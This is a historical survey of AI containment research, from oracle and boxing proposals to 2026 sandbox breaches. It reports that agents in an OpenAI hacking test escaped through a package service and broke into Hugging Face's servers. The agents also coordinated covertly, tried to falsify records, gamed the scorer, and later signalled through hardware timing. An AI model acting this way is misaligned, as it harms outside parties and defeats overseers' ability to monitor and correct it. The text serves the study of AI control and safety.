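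According to Pérez-Acle, one widely used operating system component already admits extensions only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) extended this idea to AGI. As in Christiano's encrypted box, a powerful AI would do the hard work of finding the proofs, and people would only need to understand the specification and trust the checker.

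Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that it is impossible to decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that engineers could instead build models from a limited set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also wanted every model to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, which removes the halting problem by design.

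Many existing systems already meet the last condition. A language model that may write at most a thousand words always stops. It is hard to check because it has so many possible inputs. If it accepts inputs of a thousand symbols from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

### Finite machines

Turing's result applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ different states. If it takes no new input and has not done harm after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same harmless steps forever. A procedure could therefore always answer the safety question for a real machine.

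Limiting the program's memory helps very little in practice. A program with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A checker that followed it through all of them at a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can avoid this kind of running time on every program. Suppose the checker only has to decide whether a program will do harm within the next hour. Somebody can write a program that runs the checker on itself, does the forbidden act if the result is "safe", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the result, the result is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly as long as running the program would.

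He tried eight checkers against programs written in this way. The one that ran each program for its full time limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong. So operators may as well run a suspect program in a sandbox and block the forbidden act if it happens. The theorem does not apply to such a monitor, because it can intervene without predicting what the program will do.

Randomly generated programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, and 1.6% of them did the forbidden act. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while watching for 128 steps missed none. Difficult cases arise mainly when somebody writes a program to defeat the checker. Ordinary software is seldom written that way, which supports the everyday confidence that Alfonseca and colleagues described. An AI that suspects a test and wants to pass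 it is more like a person trying to defeat the checker than a random generator, so the simulations are poor evidence about Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### What counts as harm

In Alfonseca's proof, harm is a single instruction that anyone can recognise. This makes the theorem stronger, because the checker fails even when harm is perfectly defined. But it also leaves out the difficulty of recognising harm, which would be the biggest problem for someone trying to contain an AI.

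The physicist Matthew Fox, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), defined a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information, either in its answers or in the way it computes them. A machine could write a secret on its tape and erase it before answering, and anyone watching the tape would learn it. Alfonseca and colleagues had also relied on Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Fox pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program computes, some of which are easy to answer, such as how many states a machine has. He concluded that it remains open whether containment in his sense is decidable.

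His objection does not overturn the halting argument, which does not rely on Rice's theorem. But it does show that the argument assumes, generously, that the computation in the first part of the program can hurt nobody. Under Fox's definition, that computation might leak something while it runs. Fox still expected containment to be undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky had talked gatekeepers into releasing him. That is a weak reason, because the games are evidence about whether people give in, not about whether a procedure could predict it.

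Keepers can define some kinds of harm precisely, such as opening a network connection or writing to a forbidden file. Critics objected that nobody can yet state "don't harm humans" formally. *Provably safe systems* replied that proofs could still achieve a great deal for properties that are easy to specify. It is much harder to prove an AI's answers safe, because the harm may come from what a reader does with them. To prove that no answer will lead anyone to do something disastrous, engineers would need a formal model of the reader as well as the machine.

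## What researchers worked on instead, 2014–2022

A container proven secure can keep an AI off the network, but it can't make the AI's answers safe to act on. Between 2014 and 2018, the main research agendas in AI safety focused on what an AI would want and whether it would let people correct it. This was a smaller shift away from boxing than it appears, because few researchers had ever worked on confinement and several of them continued.

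### Confinement in the research agendas

On 23 December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which covered six topics. Four concerned agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, make decisions, reason about mathematical facts it has no time to work out, and trust successors more intelligent than itself. The other two were how agents could learn human values and tolerate their designers' mistakes. The paper mentioned containment in one clause, as another area where research could prove fruitful.

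Soares and Fallenstein's case against relying on confinement drew on a 2002 experiment. Bird and Layzell used a search program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligence to find far stranger uses for its hardware, which would make it hard to contain if it had a reason to escape. They concluded that designers must learn to build agents that have no such reason.

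The experiment is good evidence that a search can find physical channels nobody planned. It also gives some support to Chalmers's proposal to confine AI to virtual worlds, because the program could not have found the trick on a simulated board that had only the features the simulation's designers thought relevant. But an AI in a simulation still runs on a real computer, and the simulation does not close that computer's physical channels.

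MIRI left containment out of its six topics, but not necessarily because it thought containment worthless. Soares and Fallenstein preferred topics that few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they called absolutely crucial, because an active community already worked on it. Yampolskiy had recommended confinement partly because related fields such as network security were well funded, which would have counted against it by MIRI's criteria.

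In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated an open letter that eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the priorities behind the letter. One paragraph says that "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly in less controlled settings may be useful if other safety problems remain unsolved. If a container for every kind of AI proved too difficult, Russell and colleagues suggested designing a particular AI and its container together. They gave more space to learning values and to systems that accept correction.

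By contrast, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer document for people seeking grants, devoted most of a section on pages 16 to 19 to containment. Its contributors included James Babcock and János Kramár, who later wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* with Yampolskiy. The survey's questions covered people as well as software. Researchers could repeat the AI-box experiment and this time record the strategies on both sides. Laboratories could stage false alarms to see how operators decide under pressure, require two people for critical commands, and study how governments prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Another question was how to dispose safely of a boxed AI's hardware. The survey's main test of success for containment software was whether leading AI researchers adopted it.

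*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, had more influence on machine learning researchers. It described five problems: unwanted side effects, systems that cheat on their reward, supervision of tasks that people cannot practically check in full, dangerous experiments during learning, and situations unlike those in training. Containment was not among the five, though the paper suggested tripwires and a sandbox around the reward signal as defences against cheating. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the encrypted box six years earlier, was a co-author.

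By 2018, boxing and oracles together received only a few sentences in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which put them under the heading "Other" and cited seven works. Everitt and colleagues thought it might be infeasible to confine a highly intelligent AGI but still useful to constrain more limited ones. One of the seven works, by Trask, showed how to train a neural network under homomorphic encryption, which put a small part of Christiano's proposed box into practice. The shorter conference version of the review omits the "Other" section. The review's chart of research agendas lists oracles only under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong worked. The Berkeley agenda included sandboxes, but to protect an AI from outside attackers.

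Nobody seems to have counted the people who worked on boxing, but they were clearly few. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote two of the seven works in the review, and the same three people wrote both of the main papers on containers. Everitt and colleagues reported that AGI safety had grown significantly since Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Most of the growth their review describes was in other topics, so boxing's share of the field shrank mainly because the field grew.

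### Values, correction and interruption

The largest part of the new work was value learning, in which a system learns what people want from their actions or from their judgments of its behaviour. In one well-known case, a program learned acrobatic helicopter flight by observing a human pilot and came to fly better than the pilot. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour, then trained the system to behave as those people preferred. This let people without technical skills teach it behaviour that would have been hard to program.

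However, a system may learn the wrong rule from its training examples. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system trained to label many scenes of happy people as good. The simplest rule that fits those scenes might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, so the system might build smiling mechanical dolls.

A second line of work, on corrigibility, tried to make systems accept correction. The standard problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Armstrong's utility indifference, one of the 2012 oracle methods, partly solves this. Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. If it knows that the person understands the goal better, it will treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. But it may ignore the command if it thinks the person is probably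 making a mistake, and Everitt and colleagues noted a debate about whether that is a fault or an advantage.

Safe interruption is a narrower problem that concerns systems that learn by trial and error. If people stop a warehouse robot whenever it goes out in the rain, and it loses reward each time, it may learn to stay indoors in all weather or to avoid the person with the switch. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) altered common learning algorithms so that interruptions don't teach the system to prevent them. In its second agenda, also from 2016, the former Singularity Institute looked more generally for ways to avoid giving systems reasons to treat their operators as adversaries.

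The grant survey recommended extra safeguards during the study of any potential superintelligence, even if the other problems seemed solved. Babcock and colleagues also didn't expect this work to make containers unnecessary.

### An oracle paid only for hidden answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applied the same concern with incentives to oracles. It assumed that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle was in a perfect box, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-seeking oracle would give that answer. If people always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also gain nothing by answering well.

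Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, hides a few answers at random. When an answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer against it and pays the oracle accordingly. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not, F is the quantity people asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. One such rule is 1 − (F − o)².

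In the earlier bank example, an alarming forecast starts a run and raises the chance of failure from 10% to 95%. F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. Suppose the system hides 1% of its answers, and customers stay calm if it publishes a forecast of 10%.

| Forecast | Expected reward if published forecasts count | Expected reward if only hidden forecasts count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
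| 95% | 0.95 | 0.0019 |

An oracle rewarded for its published forecasts would score slightly higher by starting the run. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only in the 1% of cases where nobody reads its forecast. In those cases there is no run, and the best answer is 10%. The oracle has no information about which case it is in, so it gives the public the same answer.

The oracle must not know whether people will read a particular answer. If it knew they would, it would have no incentive to get that answer right. It must also be unable to influence the random choice of which answers to hide, because it is rewarded only for hidden answers and would gain from having more of them hidden.

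Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw a prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the prediction was public, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its public predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle trained to be right in public could have forecast 10.5 for the same company, which would then have made exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's public predictions are less accurate, but it has no incentive to influence profits.

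The oracle's answers therefore describe a world in which nobody has read them. This is useful for warning people what will happen if they do nothing, but less useful for predicting how an announcement will turn out. The method also works only for questions that a machine can eventually score. People who ask whether a medical treatment works must be willing to test it in the cases where they never see the answer. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question in those cases, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's reply.

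Feedback is also scarce. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden from people and only hidden answers are scored, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a subject needs about 100,000 questions. Hiding answers more often speeds up learning but leaves people without an answer more often. If the answer is a long text instead of a number, the oracle could also try to manipulate the software that scores it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee depends on scoring that the oracle can't manipulate.

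### Short answers, with a reason to give good ones

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. Yampolskiy's protocol similarly limited the damage from a bad answer, but it gave the AI no reason to provide a good one. The low-bandwidth oracle receives a reward based on how good its answer is. If people ask which of ten companies' shares will do best next week, it might receive 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.78 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

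The oracle's reward for each answer must depend only on what happens before the next question. If the reward also depended on later questions, the oracle could combine harmless answers into an escape plan, as it could under Yampolskiy's protocol. With the limit in place, it has no incentive to carry out a plan that spans several questions.

People can use this design for questions that are hard to score automatically. For example, to decide which of many research projects to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective.

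But people always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can still make a prediction come true by announcing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies, which rules out the bank question.

Longer answers could again be dangerous. If the keepers trust any message of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities, they might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles may each supply half of a dangerous message, because both would benefit from release. The keepers also have to guess how short a message must be to be harmless, because nobody knows how to work that out for a superintelligence.

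### An agent that shares its box with a person

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter applied the same reasoning to an agent that can hold a conversation. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, puts the computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who talks to the agent and rewards it during an episode of limited length. The agent is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

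Even if the agent persuaded the operator to act for it outside the room, the result would come too late to earn it any reward. The agent therefore has no reason to seek money, computers or allies there. This proposal is meant to remove a persuasive AI's incentive to influence the outside world, whereas earlier ones were meant to block that influence.

The agent also has to learn that its rewards do not depend on what happens outside the room after an episode ends. It learns its model of the world from experience, and a model that gets this wrong might fit everything it has seen. An agent with such a model might try to influence events outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter addressed this by penalising models that take more memory to compute, assuming that modelling the outside as well as the room needs extra memory. Under that and several other assumptions, they proved that the agent eventually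 stops seeking outside power. They also proved that it eventually earns reward at least as well as a human mentor who sometimes takes over to show it new behaviour.

The proof shows that the agent is safe "eventually," but it doesn't give a date by which an actual agent would be safe. The algorithm also needs far too much computing power to run. The result is theoretical, in the tradition of Hutter's AIXI, and is mainly useful as a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently intelligent agent must seek power.

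Two practical problems would remain even with enough computing power. The agent can still gain by threatening or flattering the operator, who controls its reward and is locked in with it. The operator also leaves with whatever advice the agent gave. Because the agent cares only about the operator's approval before the door opens, it has no motive to hide a trap in that advice or to make the advice good in the long run.

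### Layers modelled on a nuclear power plant

The futurist Alexey Turchin tried to combine nearly all previous proposals. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) compared a self-improving AI to a chain reaction and borrowed the layered defences of nuclear engineering. The first layer is an AI designed to fail safely, as reactor designers try to make a runaway reaction physically impossible. The second detects the start of a runaway and shuts the system down, like emergency control rods. The third is the box itself, like the concrete building around a reactor. The last is a set of measures against an AI that has already escaped, such as cutting off the internet.

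Turchin put the box third because he thought it gave weaker protection than the second layer, in which an observer reads the AI's thoughts. If the keepers ever needed the box, he thought, they had probably already failed, and he guessed that it might then stop a hostile AI about 10% of the time. He expected more from the second layer because an AI can't hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so the observer might catch that decision, perhaps for only a millisecond. This is an answer to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it works only if the AI's reasoning is readable, and Turchin acknowledged that most neural networks are opaque. It would also fail against a system that had learned deceptive habits in training without ever explicitly deciding to deceive.

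Turchin argued that many weak measures add up. If thirty independent measures each have a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This result depends heavily on independence, and the chance would be about 21% if only fifteen of the measures were really independent. Turchin mentioned the objection that an AI clever enough to defeat one measure may be able to defeat the rest, or find a route that avoids them.

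Using an AI fewer times would also reduce the risk. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, people have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely, but a disaster is practically certain over a million uses. Turchin therefore wanted people to save the most general systems for a few important questions. For example, they might ask such a system once to write a narrower program that searches for new drugs, and then use only that program.

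Turchin hoped his design would keep an AI of roughly human ability from becoming a superintelligence, which he didn't think it would hold. He guessed that a system equivalent to about ten people working together might be useful and safe. His full design might take hundreds or thousands of people years to build and cost billions of dollars, and new forms of AI could make it obsolete as soon as it was finished. A very well isolated AI would be good for little except abstract mathematics. He also thought owners who trusted the box might run riskier experiments, and pointed out that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a test that simulated an accident.

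One of his ideas was to make the AI's program so large that a leak would be slow and easy to notice. He estimated that GPT-3, which he called the most powerful AI of 2020, would fit in about 175 gigabytes. That is small enough to send over a mobile connection in less than four hours at 100 megabits per second.

### How language models passed the box by

The confinement proposals assumed that developers would start with a sealed system and then decide what to let in and out, but developers of language models started with human text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in February 2019, on about eight million web pages, and GPT-3, described in May 2020, on a much larger collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. These developers couldn't easily have met Chalmers's condition that nothing about people should leak in, because the models got their abilities from human text.

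OpenAI then opened the models to users in stages. It held back the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019 for fear that people would misuse it. It offered GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free, and more than a million people signed up within days. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had recommended screening people who talk to an AGI and training them to resist persuasion, but no one did this for ChatGPT's users. Turchin had proposed a limit of a thousand careful uses, which these users would have reached within minutes.

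The restrictions OpenAI did impose were mostly meant to stop people from doing harm with the model, not to contain the model itself. Other developers gave up even physical control of their models. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, for anyone to download, after which nobody could switch off every copy.

Researchers next gave models access to tools. In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, which described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and following links. They judged GPT-3 nowhere near capable enough to cause harm by affecting the world through its web requests, but warned that the risk would grow as models became more capable. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies'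 services.

WebGPT's developers had a reasonable case for not confining the model they were testing. GPT-3 often lost track of a simple argument, and nothing suggested that it could plan an escape. Many earlier advocates of boxing had worried only about systems at or above human level, so they would not necessarily have objected. It was harder to decide when to start confining models again as they improved. Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected careless developers to skip confinement because a confined AI is less useful. Careful developers of language models skipped it too, because the systems seemed too weak to need it, and each improvement was made to a product that already had users and connections to other software.

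## Containment at AI developers, 2023–2026

Once language models could run code and use other programs, their developers needed a safe place for them to do so. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company uses sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, for some of its training and testing. The model chooses an action, such as editing a set of slides, and the sandbox carries it out. The sandbox restricts what code the model can run and whether the results can affect anything outside, and for some tasks it has no internet connection. Developers thus returned to containment as ordinary engineering, for systems well short of superintelligence. Some researchers are also planning again for models they do not trust, with safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

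### Suleyman's argument for containment first

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, wants containment to come before alignment. He uses "containment" more broadly than Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy did. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), it means people's overall ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology, using tools that include audits, laws and treaties. A sealed test environment would be one small part of that.

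In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called for AI that is superhuman only in particular fields and that must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". The text on his company's site, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, adds that a superintelligence could keep improving itself, so people would have to "contain and align it not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government would have to take part. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to this problem.

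Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He also called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In January 2026 he said that developers should establish safety and containment before they pursue full alignment, and he worried that they were blurring the difference between control and cooperation, as reported in LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development*.

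This is the old distinction between capability control and motivation selection, and Suleyman sides with the early advocates of boxing. Unlike Bostrom, who saw capability control as temporary support for work on an AI's values, Suleyman wants permanent containment.

Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* accepted that Suleyman's concern was genuine but noted that it matches what Microsoft's customers want, which is average intelligence with superhuman reliability. It also argued that today's most advanced models are powerful partly because they are unpredictable. If so, controlling them makes them less useful, as it did in the earlier proposals. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reported that sceptics doubted his pledges would survive competition. Microsoft has to justify enormous spending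 to its shareholders, and rivals such as Meta have made fewer public commitments.

Suleyman's broad definition partly addresses the sceptics' objection, since laws and treaties would bind the rivals too. But it also makes "containment first" harder to follow. A developer can check whether a sandbox has a network connection, but it can't easily tell when the world controls a technology well enough to go on to the next step.

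### The breakout at OpenAI in July 2026

Developers need their strongest containers when they test for dangerous skills, because they deliberately remove other protections. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, the company had switched off the filters that stop its released models from helping with high-risk hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

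The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, off the internet and apart from each other, so that each worked alone on its own task. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from outside.

By 8 July the agents were leaving one another messages through this service and using flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Over the following days, agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data, and that most of the activity came from a research model it had never meant to release.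 GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, played a smaller part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own part on 21 July.

OpenAI also let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

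OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and at that scale even a good container is likely to fail somewhere. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and OpenAI ran 20,000 independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 86%. The message board let other agents use whatever a successful agent had learned.

Lampson's 1973 rules would have identified the package service as the weak point. They require any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The package service had the internet access that the sandboxes lacked. It also stored what one agent wrote where another could read it, which made it a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Lampson's borrowed program also had an accomplice outside. A boxed AI seemed unlikely to have one, but in July the other agents filled that role.

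OpenAI had also not fully cleared the service between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. The secure reset that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted after every test is meant to prevent this.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. According to the report, the agents searched for the solutions online. Difficult tasks seem to have caused much of this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

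METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. To pass a task, an agent has to submit a flag, a piece of data it should be able to get only by breaking into a target program. Within hours the agents had worked out the flags without breaking in. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check how they had got the flags.

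OpenAI partly agrees in its summary, writing that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer. They were mistaken, as OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, and the attack did not improve their scores. An agent could also have passed an impossible task just by submitting the flag, and the test would then have overstated its abilities.

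*The AGI Containment Problem* predicted in 2016 that a system aware of its tests would try to pass them whatever its real abilities, and would take control of the test environment if it could. The July agents fit this prediction well. Like the paper's example of a game player that leaves its game, they needed no ill will. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

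The 2016 paper described one system pursuing its own score. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, since the results would help the others. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and it sometimes used recruiters to find agents that had little left to lose. Armstrong proposed comparing several oracles to catch one that lies, which assumes that they can't communicate and don't all benefit from the same lie. In July the isolation failed, and hundreds of agents with different tasks had a common interest in fooling the same scorer.

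The agents also tried to change the records of what they had done. In at least 20% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found clear interest in doing this, and it found falsified results in about 7%, though all the cases it noticed were small trials. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different attempts or different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

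Not every agent joined the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. A second stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. When one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another refused to allow it without explicit consent. The agents got out, but OpenAI's summary doesn't describe any of them talking a person into letting it out, as the winners of the AI-box games had to.

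OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which left out the agents' training, the quality of the safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't question the main model and had to rely on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR said this had not affected anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow period under study. One reader, commenting on a LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the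 attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The agents had shown signs of what they were doing several times before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet during training | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered |
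| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network during a test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, to which they had gained administrator access | Security staff closed the known routes and allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

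Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that a tripwire fails if developers ignore the alarm. On 27 June the alarm worked and staff traced it to the right test, but they seem to have treated it as an experimental fault because they did not yet think of the agents as intruders. Clegg and Pigliucci had suggested that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time before 8 July, but nobody in charge saw a reason to.

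CyberScoop's *OpenAI* emphasised that the behaviour had formed in May and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The two failures were connected because the research model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When an agent used a forbidden route and completed its task, it received a reward, which made later agents more likely to do the same. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run.

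Boxing proposals before 2016 mostly dealt with a finished AI inside a finished box. If the AI is still learning, a hole in the box can also change its motives, because training rewards it for getting out. A secure sandbox therefore partly shapes what a model learns to do, so the line between capability control and motivation selection is less sharp than it seemed.

### The September breach and training offline

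After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the research model and blocked ExploitGym. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It tightened the isolation of untrusted code and extended its monitoring, which examines a model's internal activity, readable reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Babcock and colleagues had classed this kind of supervision as medium containment.

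The new monitoring was soon tested. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to get onto the internet and reach a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, detection had taken 11 days from the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had improved the monitors knowing what happened in July. But it is a single case, and a breach that no monitor noticed would not appear in the record.

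OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it now trains such models without live internet access. The models learn to browse and search in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web.

OpenAI's offline world is a virtual world of sorts, but it has a different purpose from the one Chalmers proposed, which was meant to keep out information about people. OpenAI's is made of human writing and is isolated only to stop the model from acting on anything outside.

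OpenAI also set teams of its strongest models to attack the new defences. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the models had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI had kept some connections for jobs such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the attacking agents found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. Both statements can be true, but the first is reassuring only if the monitors work.

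Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the attackers also broke out of virtual machines and found a way to signal to one another through the timing of shared hardware, a covert channel much like the fluctuating load on Lampson's list. OpenAI said it had fixed several of the virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate, but such fixes only address channels that someone has found.

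OpenAI did not adopt a full air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security was worth the cost. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that sandboxing was harder than it sounds but still tractable. Lowyat.NET included both remarks in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Babcock had doubted in 2016 that developers would work behind an air gap.

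### Other developers and ordinary mistakes

Like OpenAI, the Claude developer Anthropic has disclosed attacks or other unapproved actions by its models on outside systems, according to Business Standard. Engadget includes Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI. *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Anthropic has since also begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

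In July, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in a service that the company had provided to let them install software. In September, they got out through a configuration mistake, so that breach is weak evidence about how well a correctly configured environment would hold. The old debate gave little attention to such mistakes because it was mostly about what a well-designed container must do or whether a human guard could resist a highly intelligent AI.

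### How far the incidents support the old doubts

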